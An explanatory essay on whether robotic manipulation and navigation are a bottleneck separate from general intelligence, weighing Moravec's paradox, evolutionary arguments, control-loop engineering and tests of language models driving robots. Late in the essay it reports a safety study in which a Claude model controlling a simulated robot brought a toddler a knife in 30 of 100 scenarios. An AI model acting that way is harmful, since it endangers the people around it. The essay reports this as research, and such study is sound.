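# Whether robotic manipulation and navigation are a separate bottleneck from general intelligence, and what that means for forecasts of superintelligence

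## What the question asks and how robots are controlled

Robotic manipulation is the grasping, moving, joining or reshaping of objects with a hand, gripper or tool. Navigation is knowing where one is and moving safely to a goal. Both rely on object recognition, which is identifying and locating objects from sensor data. Most people do all of this without effort, but it is harder for computers than formal reasoning, a pattern that roboticists call Moravec's paradox. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether these physical skills are a separate bottleneck that progress in general intelligence will not remove. They also disagree about whether the difficulty of these skills stands in the way of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains.

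At the end of 2026, AI is much better at reasoning than at physical tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists among the recent work of AI systems a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks. By contrast, *Where Autonomy Works*, a February survey for the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), found no robot, apart from specialised kitchen appliances, that had made a pasta dish or a salad. Robots are improving quickly at some physical tasks, though. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson posted 15 household challenges that he expected to take years. The company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid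 robots, and they beat it*. Rivière and Denain put the company's average success rate on these tasks at around 52%, so completing a challenge does not yet mean that a robot can do the task reliably.

An early version of the question dates from October 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, was hosting a weekly reading group on the forum LessWrong about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year. The fifth week's thread, *Superintelligence 5*, opened on 13 October and covered the forms Bostrom thought a superintelligence might take: one that does what a person does but faster, one made up of many smaller intellects working together, and one that manages intellectual tasks no human can do in practice. Asked whether Bostrom had missed any forms, a participant writing as SteveG brought up physical skill. SteveG wrote that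 the ability to handle objects might well relate to other forms of intelligence, but that forecasters should consider it separately because robots combine hardware with software and progress differently. SteveG added that superintelligence would "seem a lot more 'super'" if someone first solved object recognition, indoor navigation and manipulation.

The word "seem" makes this a modest claim. A system that designs drugs but cannot pick up a pill bottle would look less impressive than one that does both, and it might change the world less, but it could still be built first. SteveG did not say that physical skills had to be solved beforehand. It was also not obvious in 2014 whether robotics or general intelligence would advance faster. In the same thread, SteveG thought that machines might suddenly outdo people at mapping a room and recognising its contents, without comparable progress towards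 artificial general intelligence.

### Distinct, lagging, necessary

Arguments about robots and superintelligence often conflate three claims: that physical skills are distinct from reasoning, that they lag behind it, and that superintelligence requires them. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Physical skills are distinct from general intelligence if better reasoning does not, by itself, improve them. They could be distinct without lagging behind reasoning. Autonomous submersibles already survey pipelines commercially, and warehouse arms handle thousands of types of object. According to Rivière and Denain, these jobs are done by purpose-built systems that don't need general intelligence. If language models had stalled ten years ago, these physical skills would now be ahead of reasoning.

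Robots might also lag for a simpler reason, such as slow computation, rather than because moving is deeply different from thinking. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose language models on simulated and real robots in *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic study. They paused the simulator while a model worked out its next action, but models that commanded a simulated arm directly still completed only 0 to 5.5% of kitchen-style tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. Slow computation therefore explains only part of the lag. More reasoning also made little difference for most of the models, which is some evidence that robotics is a separate bottleneck from general intelligence. However, Claude Mythos Preview, generally the strongest model in the study, did benefit from more reasoning when it steered a four-legged robot with high-level commands.

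Whether superintelligence needs physical skill depends on what superintelligence is and what it takes to build one. Someone can accept that robots lag for reasons specific to robotics and still expect a superintelligence that works entirely through computers. It is also possible to think that superintelligence needs physical skill but expect robots to be ready well before the rest of it.

### What counts as superintelligence

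Bostrom's definition of superintelligence refers to cognitive performance. A system that outthinks every human in science, strategy and persuasion would meet it even if it had never moved an object, unless controlling a hand counts as cognition. There is a case for counting it, given how much computation it takes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, and here it means AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, which excludes most plumbing and nursing.

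Genewein and colleagues draw the lines differently. They define AGI as matching the median human on most "cognitive" tasks, and superintelligence as having superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. They set the bar for superintelligence above what tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could achieve in ten years of work on a single problem. Their second definition is not restricted to cognitive tasks. Cooking, surgery and bricklaying are domains of human activity, so under a literal reading, a system without capable robots would not qualify, however good it was at mathematics. They probably do not intend this. They leave forecasts of general robotics out of their scope, though they acknowledge that the interfaces through which AI acts on the world will matter greatly.

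If the definition of superintelligence includes physical work, superintelligence can't arrive until robots can do that work, and adopting this definition can make a forecast years later without any new facts about AI. If the definition doesn't include physical work, the question is whether any step toward superintelligence requires machines that can do what human hands now do.

Even "remote work" can include physical tasks, because people can control robots from a distance, which is called teleoperation. They do this to get a job done or to record training data. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Implementation* describes a project in which an operator wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset moves a robot's upper body. The team recorded more than 150 examples of one task this way. That operator could in principle sit in another city. An AI able to do everything a remote worker can do would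 therefore have to control the robot as well as the operator does, and AGI would then include a good deal of manipulation. Forecasters who define AGI by remote work generally seem to have desk jobs in mind, but their definition isn't limited to them.

### "Put the cup in the sink"

How a robot carries out even a small request depends on its body. A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move, roughly one for each powered joint. The Franka Panda arm that Berman and colleagues used has 7, the four-legged Unitree Go2 has 12 and the humanoid Unitree G1 has 29. It takes six numbers to specify where a hand is, three for position and three for orientation. A seven-joint arm can therefore hold a cup in the same place with its elbow in many different positions, and the software must keep choosing among them while the arm moves.

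A robot asked to put the cup in the sink must recognise both objects in its camera images and, if there are several cups, work out which one the speaker means. It must also localise the cup, which means turning a patch of pixels into a 3D position relative to its hand. A system can recognise an object but fail to localise it. Berman and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real Go2 robot around an office using a camera view with a crosshair drawn on it. The model correctly identified a small bin, reasoned that it was out of the way because it lay to the left of the crosshair, and walked the robot into it. The robot caught a leg on the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres.

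A test in simulation also supports this. The team gave the models a cursor to move over the image from the gripper's camera, which reported the object and distance at the selected point. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Overlays that labelled the objects in the scene had barely helped, so identifying objects was probably not the main problem.

Next the robot needs a path that avoids the table, the tap and any people. If the sink is within reach, this is a path for its arm, and if the sink is across the room, it is a path for its whole body. Precision matters far more at the end of the path than at the start. Rivière and Denain note that a 10 cm error is harmless when a robot crosses a room but ruinous when it reaches for a glass.

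To plan the grasp, the robot chooses where its fingers will touch the cup and which side its hand will approach from. It might grasp the handle, the rim or the sides, depending on whether the cup is full and what is next to it. Once the fingers make contact, the robot has to control their force. The cup slips if the grip is too weak, and a paper cup folds if it is too strong. Contact is also when the surroundings begin to react to the robot's actions. In Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up*, Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, says dancing is simpler for a robot than most other tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything."

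Errors compound across the steps of a task. A robot that completed each of six steps 90% of the time, and could not recover from mistakes, would finish the job about 53% of the time. Most mistakes are recoverable, but only if the robot detects them soon enough to respond.

### Slow and fast loops

How quickly a robot can respond depends on the speed of its control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and moving. Engineers measure this speed in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). In *Leap-VLA*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate that the meaning of a scene (which objects are there, roughly where, and what the task requires) changes about once a second. Reacting to contact and to small movements takes 20 to 50 Hz. A robot can therefore recognise the cup, choose the sink as the goal and plan the route in a slow loop, but it needs a faster one to close its fingers and correct for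 a slip.

A walking robot needs faster control than a fixed arm because it has to balance constantly. Berman and colleagues put real-time control of their legged robots at roughly 83 Hz, while the language models they tested ran at 0.2 to 0.4 Hz, or one action every 2.5 to 5 seconds. An arm bolted to a bench can wait that long for its next instruction, but a humanoid would fall over.

Many recent robot models deal with this spread by dividing the work. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. In the divided design, a vision-language model takes in the picture of the kitchen and the sentence about the cup and produces a numerical summary of the scene and the task. A smaller network combines that summary with current readings from the robot's sensors and outputs the next short run of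 movements. The survey *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (2025) traces the idea to dual-system theory in cognitive science, which distinguishes slow deliberation from fast intuition.

Helix, a well-known example from the company Figure AI, has a slow part with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a fast part with 80 million. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that adds a third layer for balance and contact. According to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, traditional systems used separate controllers for legs and arms, so a robot would walk, stop, steady itself, grasp and walk again. In Figure's own demonstration, Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, closing a drawer with its hip.

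| What happens | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose language model chooses each movement | 0.2–0.4 Hz | Berman and colleagues |
| The meaning of a scene changes | about 1 Hz | Yang and colleagues |
| Helix's vision-language part updates | 7–9 Hz | Yang and colleagues |
| A robot reacts to contact and small movements | 20–50 Hz | Yang and colleagues |
| A legged robot stays upright | about 83 Hz | Berman and colleagues |
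| Helix's fast part sets joint targets | 200 Hz | Figure AI |
| Helix 02 adjusts balance and contact | 1,000 Hz | Figure AI |

The divided design can fail when the fast part acts on outdated information from the slow part. If someone moves the cup just after the slow part updates, the fast part steers by the cup's old position until the next update. Yang and colleagues measured this effect on a simulated benchmark. Their model succeeded in 97.5% of attempts when its training matched the slow part's update rate. When they trained the two parts in step and then let the slow one update only every two seconds, success fell to 61.4%. It recovered to 95.5% after they gave the fast part the age of its information as an input and trained it on deliberately outdated scenes. The slow part could instead update more often, but as *UniFS* (2026) points out, that uses up the computing time the division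 was supposed to save.

Yang and colleagues also found that when the instruction did not fit the scene, their model still handled whatever was there. A robot asked for a cup in a kitchen that has none might start moving the plates. The researchers had to add a separate check that freezes the robot in such cases.

The divided design is weak evidence that thinking and moving are distinct abilities. Engineers separate the loops largely because a network with billions of parameters is too slow and too expensive to run fifty times a second, and faster chips would remove much of that reason. In Leap-VLA, the two loops are halves of a single model. Asking which half limits the robot's performance is more informative. The blogger ameliakmichael observed in August 2026 that robot builders often use small, freely downloadable vision-language models (Physical Intelligence's π0 has one with 3 billion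 parameters) instead of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones such as Claude or GPT. New frontier releases do not usually lead to better robots. The blogger argues that once the vision-language part can reliably find the cup and parse the sentence, further gains in understanding language or images do not necessarily improve the movements.

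## The case that physical skill is a separate and slower problem

Decades before language models, roboticists learned that better reasoning need not produce better robots. By 1965, computers could prove theorems in geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford connected their programs to television cameras and mechanical arms. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed completely.

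Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the problem its best-known form in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation was that our ancestors' survival had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection had a long time to improve those parts of the brain. Abstract thought, he argued, may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it, though this wasn't obvious until there were computers to compare them with. The book describes deliberate reasoning as "the thinnest veneer of human thought", which works only because much older and mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who disputes all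 this, quotes the passage in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology.

Moravec meant his claim to be about computation. He compared the nerve circuits of the retina with computer vision programs and estimated that matching one retina would take a billion calculations a second, and matching a whole brain would take ten trillion. By his reckoning, the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving. Faster chips would close such a gap, and he expected general-purpose robots to appear between 2000 and 2010, once they could carry computers that did a billion operations a second. These robots would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, among other tasks.

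Computing power grew about as fast as Moravec predicted, but robots improved more slowly than he expected. Desktop machines reached a billion operations a second around 2000, and a single data-centre chip now exceeds his figure for the entire brain. Yet in 2026 Rivière and Denain could not find a general-purpose robot that had made a salad. Moravec did better on reasoning, which he expected to be "quite superhuman" by about 2031. Others also expected capable robots too soon. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites a Wall Street analyst who in 1983 thought the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who in 2005 expected a robot in every Korean household by 2020. Physical skill was even harder than Moravec thought, and a shortage of raw computing power was not the main reason. His evolutionary explanation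 could still be right if natural selection gave animals better methods for using the computing power they have.

### Evolution as the designer of a learner

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, reworked the argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He notes that a skill's evolutionary age alone cannot explain how hard it is to copy, because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do.

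Erdil begins with how much information the brain holds. It has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At one byte each, their strengths would fill 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each come to 750 megabytes (Erdil gives 400), and we share a good part of it with plants. On either figure, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to list the brain's connections. It has room only for general features: the brain's layout, its learning rules and some basic instincts. In machine-learning terms, evolution searched for a good design and a good training method, while the training itself happens within each person's lifetime.

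Erdil next estimates how much computation that training takes. He counts each firing of a synapse as roughly one arithmetic operation. If 10¹⁴ synapses each fire between 1 and 100 times a second, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, similar to one Nvidia H100 chip. A person lives for about a billion (10⁹) seconds by the age of 30, so the total is:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second) × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

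AI developers already use more computation than this. Training runs for frontier models passed 10²⁴ operations around 2023, according to *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), and the models learn from far more data than a person ever sees. If AI has at least as much computation and more data, and still does worse at some tasks, the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks. Its algorithms aren't better for everything, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them, which no person can do.

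Erdil expects the brain's algorithms to be best at skills that are old and in which improvements greatly helped animals survive or reproduce. Age matters because natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance can take hundreds of generations to spread through bacteria in a laboratory. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but communicating well is of little use to an animal whose companions do it badly. The kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too new. Erdil acknowledges that he is also assuming there were better designs left to find. If evolution had quickly found the best possible way to grasp a branch, millions more years would not have improved it.

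He infers from this that the less people differ at a skill after equal practice, the later AI is likely to match them, because small differences suggest that evolution has already optimised the skill. In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch AI, illustrated this rule with chess. Raising chess programs from the level of a club player to that of a world champion took roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency combined. Human brains differ little in size or energy use, so Erdil takes this wide range of ability as a sign that evolution never optimised people for chess. Barnett contrasted chess with assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can manage. He suspected that the slower ones mostly get tired of it.

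The rule would also explain why people find the paradox surprising. They judge how hard something is by how far the best performers outdo everyone else, so mathematics seems hard and using a fork seems easy.

### The forecasts against events

In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to automate some work relatively early: the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, art that requires no physical skill, and much of what senior managers do remotely. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate because he thought it demanded more dexterity. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person too, but he didn't think their jobs demanded much dexterity.

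Two years later, mathematics and software have gone as he predicted. The Navier–Stokes proof and the translated codebase, which Genewein and colleagues give as examples, belong to these two fields. If anything, he was too cautious, since he said in the podcast that in 2023 he had expected AI to take about twice as long as it did to approach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

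The physical forecasts have also held up. In *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, Newman (2026) writes that there is still no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that ordinary people can try, and lists plumbing a bathroom and repairing an engine among the tasks robots have yet to master. Robots folding a single towel was still news on 3 December 2026, and DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, describes it as one of their trickiest tasks yet.

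The forecast about management is harder to score. Erdil thought AI would make managers much more productive while people kept the jobs for social and legal reasons, so the fact that companies still employ managers is weak evidence for or against the forecast.

These successes deserve only moderate credit, because AI was already improving quickly at mathematics and programming when Erdil wrote, and robots were already struggling. A forecaster who knew nothing about evolution could have extended both trends and reached the same list. Earlier forecasters did get the order wrong, though. As Erdil points out, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued in 2013 that computers would do best at problems for which a programmer could write out the rules, a view that deep learning overturned within a decade.

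Agency, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it when circumstances change, is a harder test of the theory. Nearly everyone has it, so Erdil's rule implies that AI should acquire it late. In the podcast, he said agency was improving far more slowly than mathematics, citing the example of Claude, which took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game. Since then, an AI system has completed the codebase translation, which must have taken a lot of planning and adapting. This is faster progress than the rule suggests, but it came in software, where training data is plentiful and mistakes are relatively easy to detect, and it may not extend to other kinds of work.

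Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied Erdil's theory to the whole US labour market. Three AI models rated more than 19,000 work tasks on four factors: how much people's performance varies, how much training data exists, how much the task depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it. Management, science and engineering scored as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least.

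This does not confirm the theory, because the ratings were based on its assumptions and not on what AI had done. Schaal also acknowledges that examples in the instructions, such as debugging software, may have influenced the models. The choice of theory still matters a great deal, because the index correlates negatively with three well-known indices from before large language models, including Frey and Osborne's. Anyone planning a career around the older rankings would tend to get the opposite advice.

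### Which tasks people count

Narayanan argues that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and see how the two ratings are related. Researchers instead cite the tasks that interest them, which are those that are easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
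| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting share prices or hit songs |

Some problems, like tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and computers, and programmers solve thousands of them without further thought. Others, like predicting share prices, are hard for both and attract little serious research because they look hopeless. If we ignore both groups, the remaining problems will all be easy for one and hard for the other, whatever the truth about tasks in general. Narayanan concludes that Moravec's paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and can't be used to predict which problems will be easy.

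Memory can produce the same illusion even without any bias in research. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. A computer that wins at chess but cannot pick up a pawn is surprising, and therefore memorable. People are less likely to remember unsurprising facts, such as that single-digit sums are easy for both people and computers, or that both find geopolitics hard to forecast. On this view, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, so there is little reason to expect machines to have either the same strengths as people or the opposite ones.

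Both objections are convincing against the popular slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers. They are weaker against Moravec's 1988 claim, which compared perception and movement with formal reasoning. Tic-tac-toe is irrelevant to whether robots lag behind theorem provers. Erdil also rejects the slogan. He thinks the difficulty of a task for people and for AI would be correlated if some skills had not been under natural selection for so much longer than others.

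Erdil's forecasting rule is more open to challenge because it covers tasks in general. Someone could test it by ranking several hundred tasks by how much equally practised people differ at them, then checking whether AI mastered them in the order the rule predicts. Erdil instead offers chess and a few other examples, and calls the rule one signal among many.

Evolutionary age may help to separate physical skills from abstract ones, but it seems to be a poor guide to which physical skills robots will learn first. Running is far older than delicate work with the hands and has surely mattered as much for survival. Erdil mentions sprinting as something at which people differ little. If age and survival value alone determined difficulty, running should be harder for robots than folding. But DeGeurin says that folding a towel is harder, and that people are wrong to find backflips and sprints more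 impressive.

### Doubts about the evolutionary story

Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that evolution neglected. Reasoning is new, but it builds on abilities that animal brains developed over hundreds of millions of years, and it may be impossible to reproduce without them. The programs Moravec had in mind, such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks, succeeded only in small worlds with complete rules. Outside those worlds, they quickly failed because they lacked common sense. Narayanan expects AI to face much the same limits as people in open-ended fields such as law and science, and calls superhuman AI reasoning a myth.

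AI's recent mathematical results count heavily against the last claim, at least in mathematics, because a neural network proved new theorems without a body or a child's experience of moving around. Narayanan can reply that mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a proof is either valid or not. He suggests that AI improves where it gets quick and accurate feedback, as in chess, and that it can't become as good at legal argument because nothing can grade millions of arguments reliably.

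Erdil's best predictions could also be explained by mathematics and software having come first because their answers are easy to check, with evolution playing little part. The two explanations lead to different predictions about work that is new in evolutionary terms but hard to grade, such as running a large company. Erdil's forecast about management is therefore the most interesting one, though also the hardest to score.

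Another challenge concerns the claim that evolution designed the learner but did not train it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador starts from the same observation, that the genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring, but his paper *A critique of pure learning* (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. It also argues that animals learn quickly because they are born with highly structured brains. The genome can still hold a compressed description of the brain's connections. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes this as two nested loops, with evolution as the outer loop and learning as the inner one. Encoding the wiring in a small genome favours simple circuits that an animal can reuse and adapt.

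If Zador is right, Erdil's total of 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations leaves out much of what produced human manual skill, because it counts one person's learning but not the evolution that shaped the circuits that person was born with. This weakens a premise of Erdil's argument but supports its conclusion, since physical skills would then take even more computation to reproduce from scratch.

### The case of object recognition

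Object recognition is a better counterexample than anything in the two-by-two table. It evolved long ago, survival depends on it, and people hardly differ at it, so by Erdil's criteria it should have been among the last skills computers learned. For decades it was a standard example of something toddlers could do and computers couldn't. Some researchers called computer vision "AI-complete", meaning that solving it would require building general intelligence first.

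Around 2012, however, the accuracy of object recognition rose sharply when researchers began training deep neural networks on graphics chips. Narayanan notes that the main ideas were in place in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. Moravec did not see their potential. His 1991 essay lists neural nets among the fads that had produced simple showcase demonstrations and then stalled on real problems.

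Computer vision succeeded partly because data was plentiful. The web is full of pictures with captions and labels, and networks could learn from them what no programmer knew how to write down. Erdil's account allows for this, since he expects AI to do well wherever it can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. But object recognition, where evolution favored humans and data favored AI, shows that evolution's head start can matter little once there is enough data.

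This also exposes a gap in Erdil's inference about the brain's algorithms. He reasons that AI has more data than people do, so the brain must be making better use of what it has. AI does have more data for language, but not for handling objects, because no dataset comparable to the web records the forces and movements of hands. So robots may be clumsy mainly because they have had so little practice.

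Physical Intelligence, the company that completed most of Benjie Holson's household challenges, takes this view. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) accepts the evolutionary explanation for why people find movement easy, but treats the paradox as a problem of sparse data. Nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. The company taught its robot model most of the challenges with under nine hours of new data each. It also tried a standard vision-language model that lacked its own model's extensive robot training. That model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average, compared with 72% for the company's own model. Knowledge from the web was not enough, which supports the idea that physical skill is separate, but the experiment also suggests that ordinary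 machine learning can supply what is missing.

AI models also still fail at some visual tasks that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that ordinary people can easily answer by looking at an image, such as how many eggs some trays can hold. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% correctly when given three tries at each, and no model answered more than 27.5% of the counting questions correctly. These scores understate how well models see in general, because the researchers removed questions that models found easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested tasks that require looking around an image repeatedly, such as counting separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six frontier models solved 9 of the 85 problems (about 11%).

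Robots constantly need to pick out objects in crowded scenes, decide where to grasp them and avoid knocking things over, and Newman does not consider these problems solved. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that recent Claude models nearly always behaved safely when they read a description of an everyday situation, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation. In scenarios designed to bring out failures, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Deep learning gave computers the ability to name what is in a picture, but they still lack much of the rest of vision, which people had assumed would come with it.

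### A lag of unknown length

The argument is most useful for correcting intuition. People are specialists in the skills that kept their ancestors alive, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also argues, and they mistake this specialization for generality. So neither a child's ability to tidy a room nor a robot's ability to prove theorems is evidence that tidying is simple. This holds whether the main obstacle turns out to be algorithms, data or feedback.

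The argument is a much weaker guide to timing. Erdil has tried to turn his reasoning into a probability, and the result gives little support to the view that robots will stay clumsy for decades. He assumes that AI developers need to find algorithms as good as the brain's, and that the search will take no more than 10⁴⁵ operations, a physical limit on how much useful computation evolution could have done. Developers had used at most about 10³⁰ by early 2025. He treats the amount needed as equally likely to fall in any of the 15 powers of ten between these figures. He expected the total used to grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 and gives a 20% chance of success by then. He halves this in case the model is wrong, which leaves 10%.

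That figure is for human-level AI in general, including the physical skills that Erdil thinks will come last. He believes the true probability is significantly higher, because developers can make up for worse algorithms by spending more on training. The estimate shouldn't carry much weight, because assuming that every power of ten is equally likely is close to admitting ignorance. Still, it shows that someone can fully accept the evolutionary argument and also think that capable robots might be only a few years away.

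Narayanan reaches a similar position from the opposite starting point. He thinks the paradox has given people "false comfort" about robots, because a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in vision. Neither he nor Erdil gives a reason why the lag must last any particular length of time.

The claim that physical skill is a separate problem is also less secure than it was in 2025, when Physical Intelligence ran its comparison. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which OpenAI's Astra, a general-purpose model not built for robots, beat the best specialised robot models at manipulation.

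## The case that general intelligence will carry over to robots

Astra's results fit a more optimistic view, in which robots gain much of their skill as a by-product of progress in general intelligence. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, made the case for this view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026), a few weeks before OpenAI released Astra. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Those jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, which require a good sense of how objects fit together and move. To do them all, an AI would have to master real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning from experience. With those skills, it could learn to run unfamiliar machinery through practice, much as a person does.

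Binder also points out that machines have long done skilled work when competent people control them. Operators began handling radioactive material with remote manipulators in the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery from a distance. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. On this view, robots mostly lack a good operator, and with one, even crude grippers would be enough for most jobs.

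Real-time control is the least convincing item on Binder's list, because few remote jobs require it. An animator can spend an afternoon on a shot of a falling cup, but a robot has to catch the cup before it lands. The comparison with a person at the controls also omits what that person already knows. A trainee excavator driver has spent decades moving a body around, and knows how wet soil slumps and how a heavy load swings. An AI might learn these things from video, but being good at office work wouldn't guarantee that it had.

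The claim is true by definition if AGI includes teleoperating a robot, so forecasts depend on whether an AI that masters desk jobs will learn robotics at about the same time. Binder does not think current systems are close to AGI, so their failures with robots don't refute the argument. But if general ability carries over, each more capable generation of general-purpose models should already be better at controlling robots than the last, even if nobody trained it to.

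Eric Jang, a roboticist who had left Google to lead AI work at the humanoid robot company 1X Technologies, argued on the blog evjang in March 2024 that software developers would increasingly face the problems that roboticists already had. Unlike a program that only moves data around in a predictable environment, one that orders a taxi or deals with a customer can't reliably detect the effects of its actions. A robot that flips a light switch has the same problem. Both kinds of developer need to search huge records of past behaviour, recognise when a model is in a situation it can't handle, predict the consequences of an action and make the system improve with experience. Because the problems are the same, Jang expected "disembodied AGI and robotic AGI" to arrive at roughly the same time.

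Shared engineering problems give good reason to expect solutions in one field to help the other, but they don't imply that both fields will finish at the same time. In Jang's comparison, language developers were short of text, while roboticists had more video than they could use and struggled to extract what mattered from it. That difference could separate the fields by years. Since then, AI has proved new theorems, while robots have only recently folded towels. But Jang thought robotics might also have a sudden breakthrough like ChatGPT's, and a two-year lag does not rule that out.

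### Ways around the shortage of robot data

The blogger ameliakmichael, who observed that new frontier models rarely led to better robots, also described how this could change. Robot developers rely heavily on recordings of teleoperation, which are slow and tedious to make. A sufficiently capable frontier model might get around this by controlling the robot itself, either issuing motor commands or building and coordinating smaller programs that do. Before that becomes possible, it could act as a supervisor, making the larger decisions and leaving the movements to a VLA or a walking controller.

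Frontier models could also help people train better robot models. They might build more realistic simulators, since current ones reproduce friction and contact too poorly to prepare a robot for delicate work. They might work out which actions produced the movements in ordinary videos, which do not record the commands a robot would need. Or they might invent new training methods, perhaps ones that need little more real-world data.

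If any of these worked well, robots could improve abruptly. A laboratory might use a newly released frontier model to build an accurate simulator, then train a far better robot model inside it. A forecast based on how much robot models improve with each additional hour of teleoperation would miss such a jump.

When the blogger wrote in August 2026, few companies could benefit directly from better frontier models. One exception was Waddle Labs, a startup trying to have agents such as Claude Code control robots, either by writing control code or by calling on smaller VLAs. The blogger did not know how well this worked, and took it as a warning that coding agents had become very useful in neighbouring fields without dramatically speeding up robotics. Roboticists write a lot of code, so if programming were their main constraint, they should have been among the first to gain. Their field may need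 data that only real robots can provide. Ordinary training on more robot data may also succeed first, in which case help from frontier models would hardly matter.

Having frontier models operate robots would also change how quickly useful robots spread. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) treats a robot as one more tool for a language model, like a calculator or a web browser. Most robots now run their own models, which engineers customise for each type of machine. Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, imagines Claude controlling robots from the cloud as a "puppeteer". The same model could operate a car or a factory arm, and every connected robot would improve whenever the model did, without new sensors or chips. Isola acknowledges that such robots still perform far worse than dedicated systems. However, any machine with an internet connection could use the same model, even if it were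 a mediocre operator. Hackers might exploit that connection.

Researchers had given Isola three reasons to doubt that language models could fully control a robot: the models were too slow, had poor spatial intelligence, and did not understand physical cause and effect well enough. Isola thinks these limits are beginning to disappear, and there are now enough tests to check whether they are.

### What models could do by mid-2026

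Berman and colleagues ran the most detailed of the early tests. They gave twelve general-purpose models control of a robot arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid and simple simulated devices, such as a pendulum to balance. They varied how much of the work they left to the language model.

| Method | What the language model does | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses each motor force or hand movement | At best 5.5% of kitchen tasks; Claude Opus 4.6 kept the four-legged robot balanced but could not stand it up |
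| Code | Writes a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands | Several models balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds |
| Training | Designs the rewards and network for a controller that learns by trial and error | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best controllers for legged robots |
| Ready-made controller | Steers an existing walking controller or supervises a VLA | Claude Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on navigation; every model completed far more kitchen tasks than under direct control |

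The researchers paused the simulator for the pendulum and the legged robots, but not for the arm, which can hold still between commands.

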